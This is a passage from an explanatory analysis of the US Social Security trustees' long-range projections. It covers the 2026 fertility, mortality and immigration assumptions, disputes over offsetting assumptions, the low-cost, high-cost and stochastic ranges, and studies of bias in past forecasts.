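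The main alternative is to ignore causes of death and extend past trends for each age and sex, as the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed. The actuaries object that the result depends heavily on the past period chosen, and that human biology will slow the gains. They also argue that publishing a rate for each cause lets readers compare it with the record in detail. The choice of method may not matter much in practice, since when Lee projected death rates in 2016 from the trends of 1950 to 2011, the 75-year balance was about the same as the trustees'. An independent advisory board appoints technical panels of experts to review the assumptions. The 2015 and 2019 panels both recommended assuming that overall death rates will decline by 1 percent a year, but the trustees have stayed near 0.7 percent.

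### How many children women will have

In 2024 the trustees cut their assumed long-run total fertility rate from 2.0 to 1.90 children per woman, and in 2026 they cut it again to 1.75. The actual rate had fallen in most years since 2007, when it was 2.12. By 2024 it was 1.60, the same as the long-run value in the pessimistic assumptions the trustees published in 2025. They have since lowered that value to 1.40.

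According to Munnell, the trustees gave two reasons in 2024 for moving cautiously. Women still told survey interviewers that they expected more than two children on average, and birth rates among women in their thirties were rising, which suggested that women were postponing births. Postponement temporarily lowers the total fertility rate even if women eventually have as many children as their mothers did. The number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years varies much less than the total fertility rate, and it has mostly risen among women born since the 1950s.

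Outside experts also disagreed about whether the trustees should go lower. The 2015 technical panel recommended 1.90, nine years before the trustees adopted it, but the 2019 panel recommended 1.95 and thought women might end up with close to 2.00 children. The 2019 panel also proposed projecting births generation by generation, which the trustees have done since 2021.

By 2024, the argument that women were only postponing births had weakened. The recovery in fertility after 1976 came mainly from women in their thirties, but since 2007 birth rates have stayed roughly level for women in their early thirties and risen only slowly for those in their late thirties. A woman who was 22 in 2007 turned 39 in 2024, so much of any catch-up by her generation should already have happened.

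To explain the 2026 change, the Social Security Administration cites the run of low fertility rates, less immigration from countries where women have traditionally had more children, more effective contraception, and changing attitudes to family life. It also cites the drop in the number of births women expect. But the latest survey, from 2022–23, was the first to let people answer digitally, and those who did tended to expect fewer children than those who spoke to an interviewer, so some of the drop may come from the new format.

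Even the lower assumption includes a recovery in fertility. The trustees expect 1.61 children per woman in 2030, 1.66 in 2035 and 1.72 in 2040, while the Congressional Budget Office and the Census Bureau expect no such recovery. Munnell welcomes the cut as long overdue but thinks the trustees may need to cut further if American fertility follows that of other rich countries. In the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections*, the budget analyst Romina Boccia says the trustees probably understate the total shortfall by almost 10 percent. Her estimate is about right if the Census Bureau's long-run figure of 1.55 proves correct. Lowering the ultimate rate by 0.15 added 0.33 percent of taxable payroll to the deficit, so lowering it by another 0.20 would add roughly 0.44 percent, a tenth of the present deficit of 4.42 percent.

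The actuaries reply that American fertility is unlikely to stay as low as in some other industrial countries, because of economic and cultural differences. They consider a rate below 1.40 children per woman "highly unlikely" for any sustained period. They do not say how large those differences are, and the latest rates they list for Canada, Italy, Japan and Spain are all below 1.40.

Waiting to change the ultimate rate also meant that most of the bad news arrived in a single report. New birth data for 2024 and 2025 changed the actuarial balance by only 0.02 percent of payroll, while the new ultimate rate changed it by 0.33 percent. Years of disappointing data had hardly affected the headline figure as long as the trustees left the ultimate rate alone.

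### The 2026 revision, item by item

Readers can measure that effect because every Trustees Report includes a disaggregation of change, which breaks down the change in the actuarial balance by cause. The 2026 figures below combine accounts from the Social Security Trustees, the Social Security Administration, and the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

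| Cause of change | Effect on the balance (% of taxable payroll) |
|---|---|
| Balance in the 2025 report | −3.82 |
| Lower fertility | −0.35 |
| Lower immigration | −0.21 |
| New tax law | −0.16 |
| Moving the 75-year window | −0.07 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.05 |
| Economic data and assumptions | +0.10 |
| Higher mortality | +0.09 |
| Other population data | +0.03 |
| Disability data and assumptions | +0.02 |
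| Balance in the 2026 report | −4.42 |

The tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, reduces the trust funds' income from the tax on benefits. The immigration item has three main parts. Fewer people arrived from 2022 to 2025 than the actuaries had estimated (−0.04). The trustees also expect more unlawfully present immigrants to leave by 2030 (−0.05) and fewer temporary or unlawfully present immigrants to arrive from 2026 on (−0.12).

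The trustees again assume that those arrivals will return to their long-run average. They expect restrictive border policies to continue in the near future, and arrivals then to rise to 1.2 million a year by 2035. That is about the average since 1999, excluding the low years during and after the 2007–09 recession.

### The dispute over offsetting assumptions

Munnell accepts the changes in this list that worsen the outlook but doubts those that improve it. She argues that the trustees, worried about changing the outlook too much at once, "looked for offsets" and found them in productivity and mortality. She considers neither change persuasive and thinks that together they mask the full effect of fewer births and fewer immigrants.

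She points out that the trustees raised their assumption for average productivity growth from 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points, to 1.62 percent a year, while the Congressional Budget Office expects about 1.3 percent. They did not change their ultimate rate. The trustees estimate that productivity has grown by 1.80 percent a year since 2019, so they are assuming growth will slow over the next decade.

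The faster wage growth is more questionable than the productivity assumption. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports that the trustees now expect real wages to grow by 1.72 percent a year through 2035, up from 1.44 percent, and an extra 0.05 points of productivity growth can explain only a small part of that increase. The Social Security Trustees also assume that the share of GDP going to workers and the self-employed will rise from an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent by 2035. This adds about half a percentage point a year to earnings growth, more than the extra productivity growth does. The share would move closer to its 1969–2019 average of 62.1 percent, but the average from 2007 to 2019 was only 60.4 percent.

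In Munnell's comparison, the trustees' mortality assumptions give a life expectancy at birth of 81.8 years in 2056, against 82.3 at the Congressional Budget Office and 83.8 at the Census Bureau. She concludes that the trustees have moved further away from the other agencies, but her table shows a wider gap only with the Census Bureau. The trustees' and the Congressional Budget Office's figures both fell by 0.2 years between the two reports, so the gap between them did not change.

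The actuaries also have an ordinary explanation for the change. They did not change any of the ultimate rates of decline. New data, including a 2024 death rate slightly higher than they had estimated, account for 0.03 of the 0.09-point improvement. The other 0.06 comes from adding 2024 to the years they use to calculate trends, which had stopped at 2019 because of the pandemic. They would have had to add newer data eventually, but they chose when to do so and which years to skip.

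An older accusation makes Munnell's suspicion harder to dismiss. In interviews with Kashin and colleagues, unnamed people involved in the projections said that Stephen Goss, the chief actuary at the time, sometimes gave in to a technical panel on one assumption and then changed an unrelated one in the opposite direction. Several thought he kept a private list of assumptions that needed changing and waited for convenient moments to use it. Goss insisted publicly that he would resist any political pressure, but he did describe a tension between adopting new ideas and "the desire for consistency and stability over time".

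Anonymous interviews from a decade ago cannot establish what happened in 2026. If the trustees did want to hide the deterioration, they mostly failed. The productivity and mortality changes together improved the balance by 0.19 points, but the negative changes Munnell lists worsened it by 0.81, and the deficit rose to its highest level in more than 40 years. One year's changes are also weak evidence, because some assumptions will move in opposite directions by chance. A better test would check decades of itemised changes for offsets that occur more often than chance would produce.

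Kashin and colleagues propose that the people who choose an assumption should not see how it affects solvency until they have submitted it. Any organization that publishes a closely watched number every year, whether about pensions or AI, would face the same temptation to keep it steady.

### Who decides

Actuarial standards in the United States require assumptions to be reasonable both individually and in combination, and each Trustees Report includes a signed actuarial opinion on whether they are. Requiring each assumption to be reasonable individually rules out deliberately offsetting one error with another. For example, assuming too many births would make the scheme look healthier than it is, while assuming that people will live too long would make it look weaker. The two errors could cancel out in the actuarial balance, but neither assumption would be reasonable on its own.

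The second half of the requirement concerns how the assumptions fit together. People who live longer will probably work longer too, so the actuaries raise their estimates of how many older people have jobs, which adds 3 percent to the labour force in 2100. The requirement also covers assumptions that are each defensible but all err on the same side, which is the opposite danger to offsetting. Compared with the Congressional Budget Office, the trustees assume more births, faster productivity growth and shorter lives, all of which make Social Security's finances look better. This seems a more serious criticism than Munnell's, but it depends on which forecasters the trustees are compared with. Two private forecasters the actuaries cite, S&P Global and Moody's Analytics, expect slightly faster productivity growth in private business than the trustees do.

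The trustees, most of whom are politicians or political appointees, make the final decision. The local news site Era-Leader lists four in 2026: the secretaries of the Treasury and of health, the acting secretary of labor and the commissioner of Social Security. The two seats for members of the public are vacant. The trustees depend on the actuaries for advice because, as Kashin and colleagues observe, almost all the expertise for making and judging the projections is in the actuaries' office. They quote Harry Ballantyne, chief actuary until 2000, who recalled that political staff would ask why the report could not assume something more optimistic, and that after some discussion "sometimes changes are made".

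The 2026 assumptions show some evidence of independence from the White House. The administration's budget office projected productivity growth of 2.41 percent for 2035, but the trustees, all members of that administration, kept 1.63 percent. They also assumed that immigration would recover from the administration's restrictions within a decade.

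## How do actuaries show the range of possible outcomes?

The deficit of 4.42 percent of taxable payroll and the 2034 depletion date depend on the intermediate assumptions, some of which will certainly be wrong. The actuaries therefore recalculate the projection, changing all the assumptions together, then one at a time, and then at random in thousands of simulations.

### Low-cost and high-cost alternatives

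The trustees give each main input a low-cost and a high-cost value as well as an intermediate one. The low-cost alternative combines all the values that would help the scheme's finances, and the high-cost alternative combines all those that would hurt them. The Social Security Trustees use these long-run values in 2026:

| Input | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
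| Annual fall in death rates | 0.27% | 0.73% | 1.24% |
| Net immigration a year | 1.62 million | 1.18 million | 0.75 million |
| Annual growth in real earnings | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Consumer price inflation | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Interest after inflation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Changes that help the scheme are not always good for people. In the low-cost alternative, death rates fall more slowly than in the other two, so pensioners die sooner. Inflation is also higher, which helps the scheme because wages and contributions rise with prices at once, while pensions follow about a year later.

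Under the low-cost alternative the combined reserves last until 2048, and under the high-cost alternative only until 2032. The cost rate in 2100 is 13.0 percent of taxable payroll under the low-cost alternative, 20.0 percent under the intermediate assumptions and 32.5 percent under the high-cost alternative. The high-cost figure is much further from the intermediate one, probably in large part because the number of workers is in the denominator of the cost rate. If 200 workers support 100 beneficiaries, there are 50 beneficiaries per 100 workers. Adding 50 workers lowers that ratio by 10, to 40, but removing 50 raises it by 17, to 67. For 2100, the Social Security Trustees project 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers under the low-cost alternative and 77 under the high-cost one.

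The retirement fund on its own runs out across this whole range, in 2031 under the high-cost alternative and in 2035 under the low-cost one, when its income would still cover 89 percent of benefits. Even if every input turned out well, Congress would have to act within about a decade or let pensions fall. The size of the later gap is far less certain.

The trustees do not assign probabilities to the alternatives. They say that actual costs are unlikely to be as extreme as either one, but that the method cannot estimate how unlikely. To estimate that, someone would have to decide how the inputs are related. Suppose that five inputs each have a 1 in 10 chance of turning out as badly as their high-cost values. The chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always move together.

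### Changing one input at a time

The alternatives also can't show which inputs matter most, so the actuaries take the intermediate projection and change one input at a time to its low-cost or high-cost value. The table below shows how far each change moves the actuarial balance from −4.42 percent of taxable payroll, according to the Social Security Trustees.

| Input | Effect of low-cost value | Effect of high-cost value |
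|---|---|---|
| Growth in real earnings | +1.15 | −1.19 |
| Total fertility rate | +0.75 | −0.81 |
| Fall in death rates | +0.66 | −0.78 |
| Net immigration | +0.42 | −0.44 |
| Interest after inflation | +0.24 | −0.26 |

The actuaries test four more inputs, including inflation and the rate at which workers become disabled, and none of them changes the balance by more than 0.34.

Real earnings have the largest effect because faster wage growth raises contributions immediately but raises pensions only as new people retire. Fertility acts much more slowly. Over the first 25 years, a high birth rate makes the balance slightly worse, since more women stay out of the labour force, more children receive benefits, and hardly any of the extra children are old enough to work. By 2100, fertility matters more than anything else in the table. The gap between income and cost that year is 3.9 percent of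 payroll with 2.10 children per woman and 10.2 percent with 1.40. The interest rate has no effect on the gap in 2100, and changes the 75-year balance only by giving distant years more or less weight.

Readers who disagree with one of the trustees' assumptions can use these tests to estimate how much a different one would change the balance. Every extra 0.1 percentage points in the annual fall in death rates worsens the balance by about 0.15. The technical panels recommended assuming a fall of 1 percent a year, which would therefore add roughly 0.4 to the deficit.

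The results depend on how wide a range the trustees choose for each input, which is a matter of judgement. The Social Security Board of Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025) tested fertility rates from 1.6 to 2.1 children per woman, and the balance varied by 1.09 points. A year later the trustees tested rates from 1.40 to 2.10, and it varied by 1.56 points. In both reports, each tenth of a child per woman changed the balance by 0.22 points, so the scheme had not become more sensitive to births. But the wider range made fertility a larger source of uncertainty than mortality. The lower limit was already 1.6 in 1996, when the upper limit was 2.2, according to the Social Security Administration's *Estimated OASDI Income Rates, Cost Rates, and Actuarial Balances*.

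These tests don't show what happens when several inputs change together. The separate effects of the nine high-cost values add up to a 4.20-point drop in the balance, but the full high-cost alternative lowers it by 5.00 points. Part of the difference may come from inputs without their own test, such as unemployment, but some of it is probably compounding, since longer lives and slow wage growth both cost more when there are fewer workers to pay for each pensioner. The separate effects of the nine low-cost values add up to a 3.96-point gain, slightly more than the 3.78 points from the full low-cost alternative.

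### Five thousand simulated futures

The stochastic model lets the inputs vary together and assigns probabilities to the results. A technical panel recommended this kind of modelling in 1999, and the Social Security Trustees introduced it in their 2003 report to supplement the low-cost and high-cost alternatives. The trustees now publish the results of 5,000 simulations. In each one, birth rates, death rates, immigration, inflation, real wages, unemployment, interest rates and disability rates fluctuate from year to year until 2100.

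Each input has its own equation, which the actuaries fit to between 25 and more than 100 years of data. In simplified form, it works like this:

value this year = intermediate value + shift for this simulation + part of last year's deviation + random shock

The carry-over from last year makes the simulated figures behave like real ones, in which a year of low births usually follows another. The shocks are about as large as those in the historical data. Until 2021 the simulations had no shift and all fluctuated around the same long-run averages, but now each simulation draws its own averages.

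Here is one year of one simulation, with invented numbers. The intermediate fertility rate is 1.75, and a randomly drawn shift of −0.10 lowers the average to 1.65. Last year's rate was 0.05 below that average. If nine tenths of that deviation carries over and this year's shock is +0.02, this year's rate is 1.65 − 0.045 + 0.02, or about 1.63. The actuaries do the same for every other input and every year, calculate the trust funds' finances, and then run the next simulation. After 5,000 simulations, they rank the results and take the middle 95 percent as the 95 percent range.

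| Measure | Intermediate | Low-cost to high-cost | Stochastic median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial balance (% of payroll) | −4.42 | −0.64 to −9.42 | −4.38 | −1.86 to −7.87 |
| Combined reserves run out | 2034 | 2048 to 2032 | 2034 | 2039 to 2032 |
| Cost rate in 2100 (%) | 20.0 | 13.0 to 32.5 | 20.5 | 13.8 to 32.4 |

For the cost rate, the low-cost and high-cost alternatives "roughly coincide" with the 95 percent range, as three of the agency's staff told pension consultants in *Social Security Update* (Glenn, Nickerson and Schultz, 2026). This gives the alternatives rough probabilities, which they otherwise lack, but it holds only for costs in a single year. For the actuarial balance, the 95 percent range is about two thirds as wide as the distance between the alternatives, and a depletion date as late as 2048 is far outside the 95 percent range for that date.

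Very few simulations have a 75-year balance as bad as the high-cost alternative's, because good and bad years are combined in the balance. A simulation with very high costs in 2060 may have ordinary costs in 2090, and low birth rates may coincide with fast wage growth. In the high-cost alternative, every input stays unfavourable for the whole period.

However, the high-cost alternative is not the worst case on every measure. It assumes a low interest rate because the trust funds then earn less on their reserves. But once the reserves are gone, a low rate would slow the growth of any debt the scheme took on to keep paying full benefits, though the law does not allow such borrowing. Interest rates in the simulations vary almost independently of everything else, so some simulations combine high costs with high interest rates and end with larger debts relative to yearly cost than the high-cost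 alternative.

The trustees list several reasons why the true range may be wider than the model's. Some inputs, such as retirement ages, marriage and the share of people who work, do not vary at random in the model. The results also depend on the form of the equations, how strongly the actuaries link one input to another, and which years of data they use. A model that bases its variation on past data cannot allow for changes larger than any in that data, including any caused by AI. The trustees write that history suggests "substantial shifts" that the model does not fully reflect. Every simulation also assumes that current law stays in place, so the probabilities do not account for changes Congress might make.

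### When the distribution has the wrong centre

The random shifts added in 2021 allow for some uncertainty about the long-run averages, but they start from the trustees' own intermediate values, so when the trustees lower their fertility assumption, fertility shifts down in all 5,000 simulations.

The trustees' intermediate values, which are their best estimates, can change by more than a reader would expect from the range. In 2023, their intermediate value for the long-run fertility rate was 2.0 and their high-cost value was 1.7, according to the Social Security Administration's *2024 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2024). Their best estimate has since fallen almost to 1.7.

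Suppose an actuary in 2023 had used a bell curve for the long-run fertility rate, centred on 2.0 with a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 2.3. That curve gives a 2.5 percent chance of a rate below 1.7. If the spread was right but the centre should have been 1.75, the real chance was more than a third, and the 95 percent range had less than a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome.

Moving the curve to 1.75 would fix the problem only if the actuary knew that 1.75 was right. An actuary who thought the two centres equally likely would need a range of about 1.5 to 2.25, roughly a quarter wider than a range around either centre alone, to account for doubt about the centre itself. Since 2021 the Social Security model has included some of this doubt, but the actuaries estimate it from historical data. That method measures how precisely past records determine an average, but not how likely it is that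 people's attitudes to having children have permanently changed, which is what demographers disagree about.

### What readers take away

Few people who read the news see a 95 percent range. In the overview of the 2026 report, the Social Security Trustees present the key results under the intermediate assumptions only, and the ranges appear about 20 pages later. In their official summary, they give a single quarter for the retirement fund's depletion. The Congressional Research Service likewise gives Congress one year for each fund in its table of key dates.

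News stories reported different depletion dates. InvestmentNews' *Social Security fund depletion date holds at 2034* (2026) used the unchanged date for the combined funds. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Social Security report predicts when benefits could be slashed* (2026) gave the fourth quarter of 2032, which was the date for the retirement fund alone, and the Washington Examiner reported that this fund would run out sooner than expected. A reader who saw both dates might have mistaken the gap between them for a measure of uncertainty, but both come from the same set of assumptions. The retirement fund's date had moved by a single quarter, from early 2033 to late 2032, which looked like a full year to anyone who compared only the years.

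There is still a good case for leading with the date, because it is easy to understand and is one of the most reliable numbers in the report. The date stayed at 2034 in 17 of the 18 tests in which the actuaries changed one input, and moved only to 2035 in the other, which assumed faster wage growth. Glenn and colleagues point out that it has stayed between 2033 and 2035 in the last 15 reports. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) says that "only Congressional action" can materially affect it. That is a little too strong, because in the simulations the date can fall as late as 2039 without any new law, but the difference is small for someone planning to retire in 2033.

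The date depends on the next few years, in which most of the workers and pensioners are already known, and the long-run assumptions barely affect it. This makes the date reliable, but it also means that the date leaves out a lot. The deficit rose sharply between the 2025 and 2026 reports, yet the combined date stayed in the same quarter. A headline that the date "holds" was accurate, but readers would not have learned from it that the long-range outlook had become much worse.

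The range matters more to anyone designing a reform. Across the 95 percent range for the actuarial balance, contributions would have to rise by between about 2 and nearly 8 percentage points. If Congress raised them by the 4.42 points needed under the intermediate projection, the increase would be too small in about half of the simulations.

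## How accurate have the projections been?

No 75-year projection has reached its last year. The first, which the trustees published in 1965, runs through 2039. Its makers assumed constant wages and prices, so even if it proved perfectly accurate in 2040, we would learn little about the present method. The projection in the 1983 report runs to the late 2050s, and the latest one to 2100. For now, the projections can be tested only on their early years and their inputs.

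Changes in the law complicate even that. Before 1986, pensions generally did not rise with prices in a year when the increase would have been below 3 percent. Congress dropped the rule, and the Congressional Research Service counts 21 later increases that pensioners would otherwise not have received. An actuary in 1983 who foresaw inflation perfectly would still have missed those increases. To judge a projection for a distant year fairly, someone would have to rerun it under the new law.

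### How errors grow with distance

In 2023 the Congressional Research Service compared projections in the reports since 1983 with outcomes through 2022. The table gives the average size of the errors in percent, regardless of direction.

| Years ahead | Cost-rate projections scored | Income rate | Cost rate | Workers per beneficiary | Reserves relative to yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
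| 5 | 36 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 31 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 14 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 9 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 40.2 |
| 25 | 6 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 37.6 |

Errors in projected income stay small because the law fixes the contribution rate. Reserves are much harder to project because they build up from the yearly difference between two large amounts, income and spending. Suppose a scheme collects 13 percent of payroll and expects to spend 11 percent. If it spends 12 percent, its spending is only about 9 percent above the projection, but the yearly surplus is half what the actuaries expected. After a decade, the reserves will be short by most of a year's spending.

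The cost-rate errors grow unevenly as projections reach further ahead. They are smaller at 15 years than at 10, and the 13.3 percent error at 25 years comes from only six projections, all for 2008 or later, when a deep recession had begun to shrink payrolls.

The most embarrassing failure came just before this sample begins. Congress changed taxes and benefits in 1977, and projections at the time showed that this would fix the scheme's finances for about 50 years. But by 1980 the trustees were warning that the retirement fund would not be able to pay full benefits by early 1982.

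### The bias after 2000

In *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) ran the first systematic test of whether the actuaries tend to be too optimistic, which averages that ignore the direction of errors cannot show. They used life expectancy projections from the reports of 1982 to 2010 and financial projections, up to 10 years ahead, from those of 1978 to 2013. For each, they subtracted the actual figure from the intermediate projection and checked whether the actual figure fell between the low-cost and high-cost projections.

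Kashin and colleagues found little bias in reports before about 2000 and a growing bias afterwards, nearly all of it making the scheme look healthier than it turned out to be. In their companion paper, they calculate that reports from 1978 to 1999 overestimated the cost rate five years ahead by an average of 0.10 percentage points, while later reports underestimated it by 1.38 points. One year ahead, the average error went from 0.05 points too high to 0.52 points too low. The early reports were not necessarily accurate, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

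Errors in the life expectancy projections were more consistent. Every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated how much longer 65-year-old men would live at 2010's death rates. The 2005 report, for instance, projected 16.6 more years, but the actual figure was 17.9. Only one of the 29 ranges the trustees published for this number included 17.9.

One in 29 overstates how inaccurate the ranges were, because all 29 were for the same number, and a single surprise could make them all miss. Such a surprise came in the 2000s, when, according to Kashin and colleagues, the death rate of 85-year-old men fell by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent a year in the 1990s. But the life expectancy ranges published after 2000 were too narrow. Almost all of them missed, whichever year they were for, including those for only a year or two ahead.

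The actuaries also expected too many births. The 2010 report overstated that year's total fertility rate by 0.15 children per woman, or about 315,000 births (8 percent of the total). Final birth records were available only through 2006, so the actuaries were partly estimating the recent past. Even so, the error for 2010 had grown from one report to the next, when new data should have reduced it. The error was less than 1 percent for legal immigration, where the actuaries follow a number that Congress largely sets.

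### How much of it was the recession?

In *The Social Security Trustees' Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)*, Charles Blahous accepted these findings as "essentially correct" but disputed what they meant. Blahous was one of the two public trustees at the time and was defending reports he had signed. He mainly argued that nobody foresaw the recession that began in December 2007. Spending in dollars was close to the projections, while revenue fell far short.

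The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the cost rate is spending divided by taxable payroll. If payroll drops, the cost rate rises even if the actuaries projected spending correctly. Five-year projections made in 2003 or later were for 2008 or later, so most of the post-2000 errors at that distance count the same recession repeatedly.

Other forecasters did no better than the trustees. Goss, Wade and colleagues, who worked in the actuaries' office, compared the trustees' economic projections with those of the Congressional Budget Office and the White House in *A Brief Comparison of Basic Financial Projections Since 2000* (2015). In 2001 all three expected too much growth over the following years, though the trustees came closest. In early 2008 all three missed a recession that had already started.

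The recession explains much less of the error in life expectancy. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, partly because fewer people die on the roads. Kashin and colleagues estimate that the recession lowered death rates by about 2.3 percent, but the errors in the 2010 report were equivalent to 5.2 percent for men and 7.6 percent for women. The underestimates of life expectancy also began years before the recession.

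But living longer has only a small effect on costs in the short run. The 1.3-year error in the 2005 report corresponds to about 151,000 extra men drawing benefits in 2010, or roughly 3 in every 1,000 beneficiaries. Blahous is right that longevity was a minor part of the financial error over those years. Longevity would matter far more over 75 years, because an error in the rate of mortality decline compounds.

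Blahous's defence of the ranges is less convincing. In a second article, *The Social Security Trustees' Projection Process*, he points out that the low-cost and high-cost alternatives describe whole scenarios, so a single input such as life expectancy can easily fall outside them while the scheme's finances stay inside. That is true in principle, and he says actual results have generally stayed between the two. Yet Kashin and colleagues found that the cost rate and the annual balance also fell outside their ranges, most often when the errors were largest, although reserves stayed within their ranges more often.

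The simulations have a short record of their own. According to Blahous, the 2003 report gave an 80 percent chance that the combined reserves would run out between 2034 and 2057. The trustees' current best estimate is 2034, the earliest year in that range. One result at the edge of the range doesn't prove the model is bad, but it is in the same direction as the other errors.

### What happened to life expectancy after 2010

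The dispute over mortality began before the two 2015 papers. In 2013, King and Soneji argued in the New York Times that the actuaries left out the effects of smoking and obesity. Goss, Wade and colleagues rejected this in *The Nature and Evolution of Social Security Projection Methodologies* (2013). In a passage reproduced by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, they explained that past death rates already reflect both, so adding them again would count them twice. That was a good point. They also argued that their critics' results fell within the trustees' published range and "should cause no alarm" (quoted by the blog Actuarial Eye). This was a weak reassurance, because life expectancy had already often fallen outside such ranges.

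By 2015 the office had acknowledged part of the problem. Goss, Wade and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* that the office's near-term projections had relied mostly on mortality data from before 2000 and so underestimated the improvement that followed. Projections from about 2013 took fuller account of the faster improvement between 1999 and 2010.

By then the faster improvement had ended. *Human Longevity and Implications for Social Security Actuarial Status* (Goss, Glenn and colleagues, 2016) reported that death rates among older people had been falling much more slowly since 2009. It also described earlier swings, with fast improvement from 1968 to 1982, slow improvement until 1999 and then another fast decade. A method that extrapolates recent experience will be late to reflect each of these changes, whether improvement speeds up or slows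 down.

The slowdown makes the trustees' long-run assumption look better, though it doesn't change the assessment of their record before 2010. The trustees assumed that mortality would fall by 0.7 percent a year. The 2011 technical panel wanted more than 1.2 percent, and the 2015 panel recommended 1.0 percent. The actual decline from 2009 to 2024, excluding the worst pandemic years, was 0.44 percent a year. Kashin and colleagues treated the gap between the trustees and their panels as evidence of bias, but the panels' mortality assumptions have so far been less accurate than the trustees'.

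The panels lacked the data that would have shown them the warning signs. When the 2015 panel met, most outside demographers had figures only through 2011. They also generally used the Human Mortality Database, an academic collection in which American death rates at older ages fall faster than in the Medicare enrolment records that the actuaries prefer. Kashin and colleagues also used that database, but got much the same results when they repeated their tests with the agency's own figures.

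Fifteen years is too short a period to test an assumption meant to cover 75. The 2015 panel's 1.0 percent was about the average of the previous 50 years, and another fast decade would make it look reasonable again.

### Did resisting pressure shut out evidence?

Kashin and colleagues offer an explanation for the bias that does not require bad faith. It draws on their confidential interviews and on psychological research on expert judgement.

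Around 2000, they argue, the actuaries came under unusual pressure from both parties. President George W. Bush campaigned to let workers put part of their contributions into personal accounts and called the system broken. Some opponents of the plan replied that the trustees' projections were too gloomy. Goss, who became chief actuary in 2001, clashed openly with the Republican head of the agency, and Democrats in Congress defended him. The actuaries responded by changing as little as possible. This protected the projections from politicians but also kept out the evidence that people were living longer.

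Kashin and colleagues argue, partly from psychology, that trying hard to be fair does not prevent bias. Experts who make many linked judgements, get little feedback and face few outside checks will drift into bias without noticing, and they tend to overestimate how well they can control it. The researchers therefore want statistical models to replace much of this judgement, and published data and code so that outsiders can find mistakes.

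Blahous, one of the interviewees, agrees that the reports lean towards repeating last year's assumptions, which makes them somewhat less accurate, but he gives more ordinary reasons. People tend to keep believing what they already believe. When the trustees cannot agree on a new figure in time, they sometimes keep the last one they agreed on. Political appointees who do not want to look partisan defer to the career staff, who have usually worked on many earlier reports.

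The timing fits the theory of Kashin and colleagues, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Death rates began to fall faster at about the time the political fight began, so a formula based on older data would have fallen behind even without political pressure. The growing error in the fertility projections is better evidence of reluctance to revise, because they moved further from actual fertility even as new data came in. The interviews add support, although readers cannot check them.

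A comparison with countries where pensions were less contested might separate the two causes. Few countries are suitable because, according to Kashin and colleagues, most with similar schemes have no forecasting office like the American one. Britain at least had data for such a comparison. In 2007 Chris Shaw reviewed the accuracy of 50 years of British population projections, and Kashin and colleagues cite his review as the kind of self-assessment the American agency should publish every year. Also in 2007, a technical panel asked the agency to check its 10-, 20- and 30-year projections routinely and to count how often outcomes fell outside the published range.

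The Trustees Reports include some information about past projections. Blahous mentions a table of past actuarial balances and another that compares the latest year's income and spending with the five previous reports. A reader would not have learned from either table that the projections had underestimated male life expectancy for 20 years.

### Can anyone tell a reform's effect from forecast error?

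The actuaries also estimate how proposed reforms would change the scheme's finances. Kashin and colleagues compared those estimated effects with the errors in the projections. They counted an effect as distinguishable from error only if it was larger than 95 percent of the errors made between 2000 and 2010 in projections one to 10 years ahead. Of 110 estimated effects over 75 years, 10 passed this test, and none of the estimated effects over 10 years did.

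This became their most quotable result, but it is probably their weakest. The economist Peter Diamond objected that projections with and without a reform share most of their errors. Suppose Congress raises the contribution rate by 1 percentage point. The trustees would project that the deficit falls from 4.42 to about 3.42 percent of payroll. If births then turn out lower than projected, and the deficit without the reform should have been 6 percent, the deficit with it would be about 5 percent. Both projections would be about 1.58 points too low, but the estimated effect of the reform would still be about right.

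In their reply, Kashin, King and Soneji (2016), in *Scoring Social Security Proposals*, set out the condition on which their claim depends:

variance of the effect = [1 + *a*(*a* − 2*r*)] × variance of the baseline

The baseline is the projection under current law, *a* is the typical error of the projection with the reform divided by that of the baseline, and *r* is the correlation between the two projections' errors. If *a* is 1 and *r* is 0.95, the reform's estimated effect has a tenth of the baseline's variance and about a third of its typical error. If *a* is at least twice *r*, the estimated effect is at least as uncertain as the baseline, as they claim.

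They put *a* at 3.5 and *r* at 0.51, which would make the typical error in the effect about three times as large as in the baseline. But they seem to have calculated both numbers from how the projections vary across the proposals the actuaries have evaluated. The projections vary mostly because the proposals would do different things, so that variation doesn't measure how wrong the estimates are.

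The argument is stronger for complicated reforms. The median proposal had five major provisions, and nobody knows in advance how workers and employers will respond to all of them. The actuaries publish no range for these estimates. A legislator can trust the estimate for a simple tax increase much more than the one for a reform that depends on people retiring later.

### Errors that cancel

A projection can be accurate even when its inputs are wrong. The National Academy of Social Insurance (2009) describes one that Robert Myers and other government actuaries made in 1934, before Social Security existed. They expected people aged 65 and over to make up 12.65 percent of the population in 1990, more than double the 5.4 percent of 1930. The actual share was 12.49 percent. The actuaries can hardly have foreseen the baby boom or modern medicine, but the extra births lowered the share of older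 people while longer lives raised it, so the two errors probably cancelled out.

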